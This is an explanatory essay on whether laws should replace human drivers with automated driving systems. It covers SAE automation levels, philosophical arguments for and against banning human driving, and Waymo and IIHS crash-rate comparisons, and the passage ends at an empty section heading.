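# Should human drivers be replaced by machines because machines can improve and people cannot?

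## What is the argument, and what rule is it meant to justify?

An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving under stated conditions, with no human ready to take over. The best-known one belongs to Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. People still do nearly all driving, and many people die in crashes. The United States recorded 39,254 traffic deaths in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles driven, according to federal figures cited in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, a 2026 article in Skeptic magazine. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) cite a World Health Organization figure of 1.25 million traffic deaths a year worldwide.

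Some philosophers, lawyers and technology investors have concluded that the law should one day stop people from driving. The usual argument is that people should stop if machines come to kill fewer people per mile. The argument from improvement is different. After a crash, engineers can correct a fault in the driving software and send the correction to every vehicle that runs it (a fleet update), while a human driver stays much the same. The argument claims that this difference justifies a replacement rule, meaning a law that requires machines to do the driving, either by forbidding people to drive or by forbidding the sale of cars they can drive.

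Disputes about driverless cars often fail to separate three claims: that lawmakers should allow machines on the road, that machines drive better than people, and that lawmakers should forbid people to drive. A person can accept the first two and reject the third, as several of the most enthusiastic writers on the subject do.

### Which machines are in question

The standard vocabulary for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which the engineering standards body SAE International defines six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, even if the car sounds warnings or brakes in an emergency. A Level 1 feature helps with steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does. Level 2 features handle both at once, but the driver must keep watching the road. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is Level 2,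 despite its name. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within its operating domain, which might be a particular set of streets, speeds and weather. Level 5 would cover every road and condition that a human driver could manage, and no company has put such a system on the market. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives a simpler test, which is that you are still driving if you are expected to pay attention.

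Only Levels 4 and 5 matter for a replacement rule. At any lower level a person remains part of the safety system, so a law that removed the person would remove something the machine depends on. Level 3 is the awkward case, because people who have nothing to do stop watching. Sparrow and Howard put the time a person needs to grasp the situation again at two seconds at the very least, and possibly more than thirty. Google ran into the problem in 2013, when an employee testing its semi-autonomous highway system fell asleep at about 55 mph; the company shut the project down and turned to cars that need no supervisor. (SAE's own use of "automated driving system" takes in Level 3. The narrower sense, Levels 4 and 5, is the one that bears on replacement.)

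Even at these levels, people may be involved remotely. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists the addition of the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" among the more important changes in that year's revision. "No human on standby" therefore means that the system doesn't need the attention of anyone in the car.

Philosophers also disagree about how capable the machine has to be. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, confine their case to Level 5. Sparrow and Howard think Level 4 is enough, provided that the car can handle cities and sealed country roads. The difference matters in practice because a taxi that works only in a mapped part of Phoenix cannot replace a farmer's pickup, and a law that assumed it could would leave the farmer without transport.

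### What a replacement rule would forbid

The broadest version of the rule forbids all human driving on public roads. The philosopher Jonathan Webber defends it in *Driverless cars* (2019). He argues that human drivers should be banned once robot drivers are safe enough to allow onto the roads in large numbers, and that people who drive as a hobby should have designated spaces. The legal scholar Michael Dorf had reached a similar view in *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016), a column for the legal site Verdict. Dorf expected the question to become a practical one in about twenty years, after a long period in which driverless cars and older ones share the road.

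A second version, proposed by Bhargava and Berkey, would leave existing cars alone but ban the production, sale and purchase of new human-driven cars for use on public roads. They reject an immediate ban on driving because most people could not afford to replace their cars at once and many have no decent public transport. Sparrow and Howard expect lawmakers to choose a similar rule, requiring every new car to drive itself and have no manual option, since owners keep their cars for about a decade. They also describe a variant that would let people drive conventional cars on public roads but not take the wheel there of any car able to drive itself.

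Lawmakers could also ban human driving only in certain places. In 2015 Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, suggested in *Driving in the Networked Age* that cities reserve some streets or whole downtowns for driverless cars, and proposed Detroit as a candidate. People could still drive on race tracks and some very remote public roads. In a companion post, *Self-Driving Cars, Equal Protection, and Federalism* (2016), Dorf raised the possibility that some new roads might suit driverless cars but be unsafe for human drivers.

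Finally, a rule could cover only commercial drivers, so that taxis and trucks had to drive themselves while private motorists could still drive. It would harm livelihoods more than personal liberty. American legislators have so far pushed for the opposite, with bills that would stop commercial vehicles from driving without a human aboard. New York's proposed "Take the Wheel Act" would require a person behind the wheel, and driving, in every for-hire vehicle. California's legislature passed a bill requiring human drivers aboard autonomous trucks of more than 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023. The Teamsters union has backed a similar measure in Nevada for commercial vehicles above 26,000 pounds.

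Permitting driverless cars is different from adopting any of these rules. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, a magazine piece in favor of driverless cars, points out that a government can allow a good thing without requiring anyone to use it. The magazine's poll found that 28 percent of respondents wanted their city or town to allow self-driving cars and 41 percent wanted a ban. In the writer's experience, part of the hostility comes from a fear that permission will lead straight to a requirement. A requirement also needs a stronger justification. Dakota Digital Academy's *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* explains that an act can be right without being the only right option, whereas a duty makes every alternative wrong. Crash data good enough to justify letting a robotaxi company operate may fall well short of justifying a ban on careful human drivers.

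### The argument in four steps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from improvement runs:

1. Driving machines improve. Engineers can find a fault, correct it, and send the correction to a whole fleet.
2. Human drivers do not improve. They go on getting tired, drunk, angry and distracted, as drivers always have.
3. Where lives are at stake, lawmakers should prefer the kind of driver that improves.
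4. Therefore lawmakers should replace human drivers with machines.

The recent Skeptic article states premises 1 and 2 clearly. It describes a human weakness at the wheel as "often permanent" and a software weakness as "often solvable" through more research. Its example is driving at dawn and dusk, when vehicles with automated features did worse than human drivers in one large comparison of crashes. Engineers can collect data on glare and shadow, retrain the software, combine the sensors differently, or limit the hours of operation, and then update every car, but nobody can do the same for the human eye. Brad Templeton's *The paradox on robocar accidents* describes how developers do this. When a team discovers a mistake, it finds the cause and changes the software at once, and that particular mistake generally never recurs.

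The argument that machines can improve and people cannot is at least ten years old. In *Why Putting the Brakes on Self-Driving Cars Is Reckless*, Buntz (2016) wrote that human driving ability "plateaued decades ago" and credited most later gains in safety to technology such as anti-lock brakes. Buntz expected computers to get steadily better, "with few upper limits".

The word "often" in these statements allows that some human weaknesses are not permanent, and the Skeptic author concedes that people may improve with training. Premise 2 as it stands above is less qualified. The argument needs a premise with little qualification, because if both kinds of driver improve, premise 3 no longer singles out the machine. The statements also compare a fleet, improved over years by a staff of engineers, with one person's nervous system. The fair counterpart of a fleet would be the whole population of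 drivers, together with its licensing rules, police and roads, and it is much less obvious that a population stays the same.

Neither writer goes on to step 4. The Skeptic author wants regulators to permit driverless cars where they are safer and restrict them where they are not, and objects to laws that force a human back behind the wheel. Buntz wanted driverless cars permitted early, arguing that software improves faster when it drives on real roads. Hoffman comes closest to making the whole argument. He predicted that every car would benefit from the others' experience and that innovation would therefore speed up, and he said society should make driverless cars "mandatory in the vast majority of spaces". But his case rests at least as much on the hours passengers would get back as on the lives saved.

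The philosophers who defend a ban on human driving mostly don't base their case on machines' ability to improve. Bhargava and Berkey set four conditions for their conclusion, covering availability, cost, usefulness and risk to others, none of which concerns improvement. Their comparison with drunk driving would be just as strong if the machines never improved again. Progress plays a supporting role in Sparrow and Howard's argument, as their reason to expect that machines safer than the average driver will soon be safer than the best driver.

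The argument's moral force depends mainly on premise 3, which none of these writers defends at length. The closest thing to a legal basis for it is Dorf's remark that prudent regulators raise the standard as safety equipment improves. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, and nobody would now defend selling a car without them. But regulators in that example respond to an improvement that already exists. Premise 3 goes further, because it would have them give weight to improvements still to come.

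### The same reasoning about other operators

The four steps are not specific to cars. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan used the same reasoning about hiring managers and hospital software in a 2019 *New York Times* column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, which drew on two studies he co-wrote. In the first, researchers answered real job advertisements with invented résumés and found that a white-sounding name raised callbacks by 50 percent. The study took months of covert work and did not show which firms were at fault. The second examined an algorithm that helps allocate health care for roughly a hundred million people. Its designers had used past spending as a measure of sickness. Because less money is spent on black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software understated black patients' needs. Removing the bias would more than double the number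 of black patients who received extra help.

The researchers found that flaw with a statistical exercise, and both they and the manufacturer soon had prototypes that would fix it. Training against implicit bias, by contrast, appears to have a modest effect at best. Mullainathan concluded that software can be updated, while the "wetware" in people's heads has proved much less pliable.

This repeats premises 1 and 2 and adds that faults in software are easier to *find*. That claim applies only in part to driving, because a bad driver's crashes leave damage and police reports, while a biased manager leaves almost no evidence. Mullainathan also did not go as far as calling for replacement. He thought that algorithms could reduce discrimination under proper regulation, with stored data and trained auditors, but added that no such regulation yet existed. The column did not settle the matter for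 its critics. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) reported resistance from people who hold that AI has no place at all in some high-stakes decisions, an objection that the promise of fixing the software does not answer.

### Level and rate

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating "better" and "getting better" as one thing. A driver's safety level is how much harm that kind of driver causes per mile now. The rate of improvement is how fast that harm falls over time. Take deaths per 100 million miles, with invented figures (only the human starting point is close to the real one):

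- Human drivers: 1.2 today, falling by 1 percent a year, so 1.14 after five years.
- A driving machine: 2.0 today, falling by 20 percent a year, so 0.66 after five years.

The machine starts with a higher death rate than human drivers but improves faster, and it becomes safer than they are during the third year. Replacing them on the first day would still cause about 26,000 additional deaths a year at the outset, since Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year and the initial gap is 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles. A second machine that started at 0.6 and never improved would halve the death toll immediately, yet the argument from improvement gives no reason to adopt it. Waymo's reported injury-crash rates are already well below those of human drivers on comparable roads, so a real machine may be both safer now and faster to improve. These are separate reasons for replacement, and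 each needs its own evidence.

The argument can fail at any of its steps. Premise 1 assumes that the 20 percent continues and that corrections work. But an update can leave a fault in place or make some part of the driving worse. Officials in Austin reported that Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update. Premise 2 is false if training, law and better roads bring the human figure down faster than Buntz supposed. Premise 3 is doubtful if nobody is held responsible for the people who die while the software is catching up, or if the company that writes the updates counts as an improvement something that pedestrians would call a danger. Even if all three premises are true, step 4 may not follow, because permission, taxes or a narrower ban might deliver most of the benefit, and because a country that has given up human driving would have no drivers to call on if every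 car developed the same fault at once.

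## Is being safer today enough to forbid human driving?

Sparrow and Howard, and later Bhargava and Berkey, think that if machines drove more safely than people, that would be reason enough to stop people from driving, even if the machines never improved. They make the best-developed philosophical case for a ban, and if it succeeds, a lawmaker may not need the argument that machines can improve and people cannot.

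### Drivers as drunk robots

Sparrow and Howard distinguish risking your own life, which people arguably have a right to do, from risking someone else's without asking. Every driver does the second on every trip and the law permits it, so Sparrow and Howard stop short of saying that nobody has a right to do it. Governments could save many lives by lowering speed limits but choose not to. From the history of traffic law, Sparrow and Howard conclude that the public does resent risks that drivers don't need to impose in order to get somewhere. They cite strong support for drunk-driving laws and growing support for laws on passive smoking.

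From this they draw two rules. It is wrong to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, it is wrong to drive, because anyone who drives puts other people in extra danger for no gain in transport or convenience. The driver is then "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", since to a pedestrian it is as if a good machine had suddenly begun to drive badly. Under these rules, there is hardly any period in which both kinds of driver are morally acceptable, because people must stop driving at almost the same time as companies may start selling driverless cars.

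Sparrow and Howard expect the courts to push lawmakers toward a ban, and they describe two ways this could happen. In the first, a person takes over from a car's driving system and badly injures somebody. The victim sues for negligence and wins by showing that the system was much less likely to crash than a human driver. Taking the wheel of such a car becomes a serious legal risk, and pressure builds to prohibit it. In the second, an injured person, a relative or the government sues the manufacturer for selling a car that people can drive at all. American courts often judge a design by whether its dangers outweigh its usefulness (the risk-utility test), and they think manual control will eventually fail this test.

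Sparrow saw an early instance of the first route in a crash of October 2018, which he discussed on Bartneck's podcast episode *Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). After another car cut in front of a Waymo vehicle, the person in its driving seat took control and changed lanes without noticing a motorcyclist, who was hurt. Waymo's simulation indicated that the software would have avoided the collision. This route may be slow, because a court would want more independent evidence than a simulation by the company that built the machine. Suits of this kind also reach only drivers who could have let the car drive itself, which leaves out everyone in an older car.

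Speed limiters are an awkward precedent for a ban on human driving, because they would also save many lives and the public has never demanded them. Sparrow and Howard answer that people see a limiter as taking something away from the car and self-driving as adding something, so a driver who refuses self-driving will get less sympathy than one who refuses a limiter. That prediction looks doubtful so far, since more people in The Argument's poll wanted their town to ban driverless cars than to allow them. Their answer also doesn't resolve the moral question. If human driving is wrong because it puts third parties at unnecessary risk, then driving without a limiter is already wrong, however people feel about limiters.

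### The safer of two means

Bhargava and Berkey remark that the drunk-robot comparison comes with little argument behind it. (They also doubt that a robot can be a moral agent, drunk or sober.) Their own paper, which Bhargava and Berkey published in the journal *Social Theory and Practice* in April 2024, tries to supply one. It applies only if four conditions hold:

1. Driverless cars are as readily available as ordinary ones.
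2. They cost about the same.
3. They are about as effective and reliable for the purposes people use cars for.
4. Using one imposes less risk of death and injury on other people than driving does.

The argument itself then runs:

1. If one means to an end puts other people at significantly higher risk than another means that is equally available, about as effective and about as costly, a person must not use the riskier one.
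2. Driving puts other people at significantly higher risk than riding in a driverless car.
3. Driverless cars serve the purposes of car travel at least as well.
4. So, once driverless cars are as available as ordinary ones, driving is the significantly riskier of two comparably effective means.
5. Therefore, once the costs are comparable too, people must stop driving for those purposes.

If the four conditions hold, the argument's success depends on its first premise, which might be called the safer-means principle. Bhargava and Berkey defend it by comparison with drunk driving, which they say is wrong because it endangers others more than driving sober does, and the drinker could have waited or found a sober driver. Since waiting is a nuisance, this explanation requires the slightly stronger principle that a person must choose the safer means even when it is modestly more burdensome. Anyone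 who accepts the stronger principle must also accept the safer-means principle. Because riding in a driverless car is less trouble than finding a lift home from a bar, Bhargava and Berkey think the case against driving should be less controversial than the case against drunk driving.

They give no formula for "significantly", but they think any plausible view would count a 5 or 10 percent higher risk as significant if drivers impose it on a large population. Suppose human drivers were uniformly 10 percent more dangerous than machines. Replacing all of them would have prevented about 3,600 of the 39,254 American traffic deaths in 2024. For one person who drives 12,000 miles a year, the difference is one extra death in about 77,000 years of driving, and the person killed might well be the driver, whose death the principle does not count. Whether 10 percent seems significant depends a good deal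 on which figure one considers.

Drunk driving may instead be wrong because its danger exceeds a level that nobody may impose on others, whatever the alternatives. Someone drunk at a remote cabin, with no phone or companion, might have a job that depends on getting to a meeting at dawn. Waiting would be much more than a modest sacrifice, so even the stronger principle doesn't forbid the drive, yet most people would still call it wrong. If a ceiling on risk explains that judgment, sober driving remains under the ceiling when driverless cars go on sale. Traffic law offers some support for both explanations. Speed limits look like ceilings on risk, while Dorf's example of turn signals fits the safer-means principle.

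### Heavy cars, night errands and drives for pleasure

A principle strong enough to forbid human driving may also forbid many other choices. It might require people to take buses and trains, which already put others at less risk than cars do. Bhargava and Berkey reply that timetables, crowding and longer journeys often make public transport less effective and more burdensome. They find large SUVs harder to defend. An owner may need to tow or carry things, and is safer in a big vehicle when so many others are big. Where neither excuse applies, they accept that someone who drives a Hummer through streets full of pedestrians, when a smaller car would have done, acts wrongly even if they prefer the Hummer.

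Crash research has since weakened the second excuse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, compared vehicles by weight. Adding 500 pounds to a car below the 4,000-pound average meant 17 fewer deaths per million registered vehicles per year among its own drivers, and one more among the people it collided with, according to Jalopnik's *Massive Pedestrian Crushers Don't Actually Keep Occupants Safe Either, New Research Shows*. For a pickup already above the average, the same 500 pounds meant one fewer death inside and seven more outside, WardsAuto reported. IIHS's *Vehicle size and weight* confirms that bigger vehicles still protect their occupants better than small ones. The excuse is therefore good for someone moving from a small car to a medium one, but poor for someone moving from a large vehicle to a larger one.

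These differences can be far above 5 or 10 percent. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* found that in 2011–16 people in cars were 90 percent more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. Redesigned front ends have since made SUVs and pickups much less dangerous to people in cars. So unless the buyer has something to tow, the safer-means principle rules out a good share of the vehicles on sale today. Legislators have not drawn that conclusion, so either they are too lenient or they don't follow the principle. A ban on human driving would be the first law to apply it so strictly.

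Night driving raises the same problem, because it is more dangerous per mile than driving by day and many night trips could wait. Someone who drives to the supermarket at ten in the evening, when noon would have been only slightly less convenient, has chosen the riskier of two comparable means. Speed raises the problem too. Sparrow told Bartneck that capping every car at 30 km/h would cut road deaths almost to zero, and that societies refuse because people want to get to work. But the principle applies even to small reductions in speed. Driving slightly under the limit adds a minute or two to a trip, which is surely modest, and lowers the risk to others. Bhargava and Berkey could reply that the minute matters, but they define neither "modest" nor "significantly", and a law would have to define both.

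The sharpest disagreement is over driving for pleasure. Bhargava and Berkey accept that driving on public roads merely for fun is often wrong even now, before machines can take over. Ratoff (2022), in *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive*, starts from the opposite judgment and uses it to argue against a ban on human driving. He relies on John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, under which the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He takes "harm" to mean a violation of someone's rights, because a looser definition would let the state refuse a divorce on the grounds that it would cause misery.

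People do have a right against unnecessary risk, Ratoff allows, but only against risk above some threshold. Otherwise jogging on the sidewalk would be a wrong, because the jogger might knock someone over and could have used a treadmill. Now let X be the risk to others from a drive, and Y the smaller risk from the same trip in a driverless car. A person who goes for a spin instead of watching television adds X. A person who drives to work instead of riding in the machine adds only X minus Y, which is less. If the spin violates nobody's rights, the commute can't either. And the spin seems innocent, because its risk is so small. The American figures he cites for 2014, 32,675 deaths over 3,026 billion miles, come to one death per 93 million miles. (He prints 1.08 million, a slip that makes his own case look weaker than it is.)

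The subtraction is sound, so the dispute is about whether the spin is innocent. Readers who think it is can reject the ban, while those persuaded by the comparison with drunk driving can condemn the spin. But Ratoff has to explain why the state may forbid drunk driving, and he says that drink adds far more risk. He must be right if we count additional deaths, even where the ratios of risk are the same. Suppose that sober drivers kill 1.2 people per 100 million miles, a machine kills 0.24, and drink multiplies a driver's risk by five, to 6.0. Sober drivers are then five times as dangerous as machines, and drunk drivers are five times as dangerous as sober ones. But driving sober instead of using the machine adds 0.96 deaths, while driving drunk instead of sober adds 4.8. Even if the machine never killed anyone, driving sober would add only 1.2.

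Bhargava and Berkey say in a footnote that their analogy doesn't need the two reductions in risk to be equally large. They care about how little people give up by taking the safer choice. Ratoff's argument does depend on comparing the risks. He thinks the state may require turn signals because signaling by hand adds significantly more risk than driving oneself instead of using a machine. He gives no figures, and the claim is hard to believe, because hand signals matter only when a car turns, slows or changes lanes, whereas a machine that prevented most crashes would reduce the danger of the whole journey. If a risk as small as that of hand signals is above the threshold, human driving could well be above it too, once machines are much safer. Ratoff's case is much stronger if machines are only 5 or 10 percent safer.

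### Safer than which driver?

A small group of drivers, many of them young or reckless, cause most fatal crashes. Sparrow and Howard point out that a machine could therefore be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. They say that whether to introduce such a machine depends on one's moral theory. A consequentialist, who judges a policy by its total results, would introduce the machines as soon as they were safer than the average driver. A follower of Kant might refuse to expose the careful majority to extra danger for the sake of others, and would wait until the machines were safer than most drivers or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard side with the consequentialist on matters of public health, because delay would risk many lives to protect a few.

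An invented example suggests that consequentialists should hesitate too. Suppose 100 drivers cover equal distances. Ninety of them kill 0.7 people per 100 million miles and ten kill 5.7, for an average of 1.2. A machine that kills 1.0 is safer than that average. If everyone has to use it, the death rate falls to 1.0, but if only the ten worst drivers have to use it, the rate falls to 0.73. The general ban therefore leads to more deaths than the partial one until the machine's rate falls to 0.7. This assumes that the authorities can identify the ten worst drivers. Age and past convictions would help, but nobody could pick out the whole group in advance, and the more of them the authorities miss, the stronger the case for a general ban.

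Bhargava and Berkey face the same difficulty, because they assess cost person by person but compare the risk of driverless cars with that of driving in general. An extra five dollars may be modest on a long road trip but more than modest on a trip to the supermarket, and a price that a rich person can ignore may excuse a poor person from the duty to stop driving. But if a woman with thirty years of clean driving really does endanger others less than the machine would, the second premise is false of her, and the argument gives her no duty to stop.

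They could reply that she is in no position to know. Sparrow made a similar point when he told Bartneck that overconfidence might have led the driver in the motorcycle crash to take over. The law on alcohol likewise sets one limit for everybody, including people who still drive tolerably well when over it, because police can't test each driver's tolerance. This is a respectable defense of a general rule, but it differs from the argument about duty because anyone who makes it accepts that the rule will bind some people who have done nothing wrong.

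The machine's safety also depends on the rest of the traffic. Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to predict one another much better than they predict people, and they worry that drivers will learn to cut in front of a car that always gives way. A machine that is no safer than human drivers on today's roads might be much safer on roads without them. Sparrow and Howard say that banning human driving once machines reached that point would save tens of thousands of lives, but they admit it would be hard to establish that the point had come. No company can measure how its cars would behave without human drivers while human drivers are all around them. So a ban on these grounds would rest on a forecast, even though the argument is supposed to be about how safe the machine is now.

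### From a personal duty to a ban on sales

A duty not to drive doesn't by itself entitle the state to enforce it. Ratoff allows that such a duty could exist but denies that the law may impose it. Bhargava and Berkey defend enforcement by comparing it to compulsory vaccination. A person who refuses a vaccine can infect others and also weakens herd immunity, the protection that everyone enjoys once enough people are immune. For especially contagious diseases, that can require more than 90 or 95 percent of the population to be immune. They expect driverless cars to work similarly, because cars that communicate with each other can coordinate their speeds and routes. George Washington University's *Should human driving be banned in a world with self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes Bhargava making the same point.

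The European Commission estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10 percent of vehicles, 9,600 at 50 percent, and 21,700 at 90 percent. On average, each percentage point in the first ten saves about 110 lives a year, and each point between 50 and 90 saves about 300. If these estimates are right, a person who keeps driving makes everyone else's driverless car less useful, much as an unvaccinated person makes a vaccination campaign less effective.

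Experience so far fits the comparison with vaccination less well. Waymo reports low injury-crash rates on streets where people still drive nearly all the other vehicles, so much of the benefit seems to arrive long before anything like herd immunity. Bhargava and Berkey do say that each person who switches reduces the risk to others at any level of adoption. But good brakes do that too, and it somewhat weakens the special argument for compulsion, which is that the benefit depends on nearly everyone taking part.

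They also argue that a ban on sales is easier to defend than a vaccine mandate. They are plainly right that a ban doesn't intrude on anybody's body. Their other reason is that a vaccine brings a small new risk, while a driverless car only reduces the risks a traveler already faces. This reason is weaker. A passenger could die because a programming error made the car do something no attentive person would do, or because someone had hacked its software. Bartneck mentions hackers who took control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely. The total risk may be much smaller, but part of it is of a new kind, and some opponents of vaccine mandates object to accepting such a risk in exchange for a lower total.

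Bhargava and Berkey propose a ban on selling human-driven cars that would exempt cars for museums and private tracks and let people keep buying used cars for a time. The ban is a first stage, and they think the state may move over the years toward also ending the use of human-driven cars on public roads.

### The four conditions in late 2026

Bhargava and Berkey's conditions about availability and effectiveness fail today because no Level 5 car is on sale, and their condition about cost cannot be assessed without a price. Sparrow and Howard set a looser standard, Level 4, by which the answer varies from place to place. Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, is preparing for manufacturers to sell approved automated vehicles in unlimited numbers from around 2027, but it assumes that European rules will still confine them to particular uses and limited operating environments.

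Cost is harder to settle because it depends on what each person already owns. Someone with a paid-off car pays for little more than fuel on the next trip, and Bhargava and Berkey themselves expect that taking driverless rides for every trip will cost more than that for some time. But the argument may already apply to a few people, such as a visitor to Phoenix who could rent a car or take robotaxis for about the same money, and whose trips all fall inside the service area. If the robotaxis are safer for others, this visitor meets all four conditions during the stay and ought not to drive. The duty can apply to individual trips like these many years before it could support a general law.

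The fourth condition has the most evidence behind it, from Waymo's crash record, but it concerns the risk per trip rather than the number of deaths per year. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, a skeptical article filed as testimony in Oregon's 2026 legislative session, warns that safer trips do not necessarily reduce total deaths nationwide. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that total mileage could rise by up to 14 percent if people without licenses, older people and people with disabilities could all travel by driverless car. With that much extra travel, machines would have to cut deaths per mile by more than 12 percent before total deaths fell. At the 10 percent difference that Bhargava and Berkey call significant, deaths would rise by nearly 4 percent. The extra trips would be very valuable to the people who made them, but a legislature that banned human driving to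 save lives would have to explain the increase in deaths.

### What improvement could still add

If machines are already safer and the other three conditions hold, a lawmaker who accepts the safer-means principle doesn't need to predict how much machines will improve. Improvement matters only where a condition fails, and it can fix some failures better than others. A software update can let a taxi service operate on streets or in weather that its cars couldn't handle before, but it doesn't help a family that can't afford to replace a ten-year-old car.

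Progress matters most when the machine is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. Sparrow and Howard expect that stage to be short, but they base this on the general pace of progress in computing and give no measurements of driving. If progress stalled at 1.0 in the example of the hundred drivers, a ban justified only by a prediction would make ninety of them more dangerous to others.

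Even if all four conditions hold on the day a ban on selling human-driven cars passes, lawmakers have to predict whether machines will remain the safer drivers, which depends on how fast machines and people each improve. Sparrow and Howard cite figures showing that the average American car was 11.4 years old in 2014, so a rule about which cars people may buy in 2030 would still affect who drives in the 2040s.

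## Do driving machines improve, and how can anyone tell?

Few people dispute that engineers correct faults in driving software, but it is harder to show that the machines get safer as a result. A company can fix a hundred faults in a year and encounter a hundred new ones as it expands to new cities and faster roads. The argument from improvement requires the machines' crash rate to keep falling, because a rule replacing human drivers would bind people for decades.

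### How a correction reaches the fleet

A driverless taxi records what its sensors detect and what its software does in response. Suppose one passes too close to a man unloading a van. The car's monitoring may flag the event, or a passenger may complain. Engineers then replay the recording to find out which part of the software failed. The software may not have recognized the man, may have wrongly predicted that he would stay beside the van, or may have predicted his movement correctly but chosen a bad path.

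Depending on the cause, engineers can change a rule or a map, or they can collect many similar scenes and retrain a neural network, a program that learns from examples. They test the new version in simulation on the original event, then on variations in which the man steps out sooner or the street is wet. They also run it on a library of old scenes to check that the car still handles those. If the results are good, a company will typically install the new version in a few cars, watch how they drive, and then send it to the rest.

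Waymo sets the standards its own system must meet. On its Safety Impact page, the company says it judges every candidate release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the operations around it. It also compiles a safety case, a formal argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. One benchmark is a simulated human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. In another test, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the people involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are strong, but Waymo ran the simulation itself, and simulated road users behave only as their designers expect.

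A correction can reach a whole fleet quickly. In October 2025, American regulators opened an inquiry into how Waymo's cars behaved near school buses. Waymo finished correcting the fault on November 17, more than three weeks before it filed the formal recall, which covered over 3,000 vehicles. (The regulators call such a correction a recall even if no car goes back to a garage.) Nobody could retrain 3,000 taxi drivers in that time and be sure that all of them had learned what they were taught.

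### How safe the cars are now

The most useful outside evidence comes from Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS. They had to deal with companies reporting much smaller mishaps than people do. Until June 2025, federal rules made companies report almost any physical contact, so a company had to file a crash report even when a car scraped its underside entering a parking lot. People fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries.

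Teoh and colleagues took 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged the duplicates into 977 incidents. They discarded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or weren't crashes, which left 736. For each of these, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car hadn't carried expensive sensors and a company's name. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22 percent), and they treated each maybe as a yes, which raised the machines' crash count.

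Of those crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. The cars had driven about 50 million miles, so they crashed 1.28 times per million miles. People in the same urban areas and years crashed 4.06 times per million miles, with freeways left out on both sides. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The results varied by city:

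| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

We can conclude almost nothing from the Austin figure, because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The injury figures have a different weakness, which is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues give this as one reason the injury rate is so low.

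Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three instead of the 58 expected from the human benchmark. The comparisons cover only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles to analyze. None of the cities gets much snow.

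The crash reports behind these figures are public, and Waymo has published its method in peer-reviewed papers. Estimating the human crash rate for comparison takes more judgment. Waymo raises the estimate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes it assumes people don't report, and weights it toward the neighborhoods where its taxis drive most. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would drop from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would drop from 82 percent to about 74 percent.

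The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo sets the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes, and their area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busiest streets. Waymo does much better than human drivers in both comparisons, by 90 percent and 76 percent respectively. But two careful teams differ fivefold on how often people crash, so a modest change in Waymo's percentage from one year to the next could easily come from the benchmark.

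Critics such as the transportation writer David Zipper argue that the public still has too little data to conclude that robotaxis are safer than people, especially when it comes to deaths. Waymo agrees about deaths, and does not report them separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Analysts also worry that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Some harms don't appear in crash data at all. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to a news article reproduced on thevergetoday.pages.dev, and companies rarely have to report such delays to the federal government.

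Another objection is that the human average is a low standard because it includes drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models. Nobody has a good comparison with sober drivers yet, because no agency records how many miles people drive sober.

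### Has the crash rate fallen?

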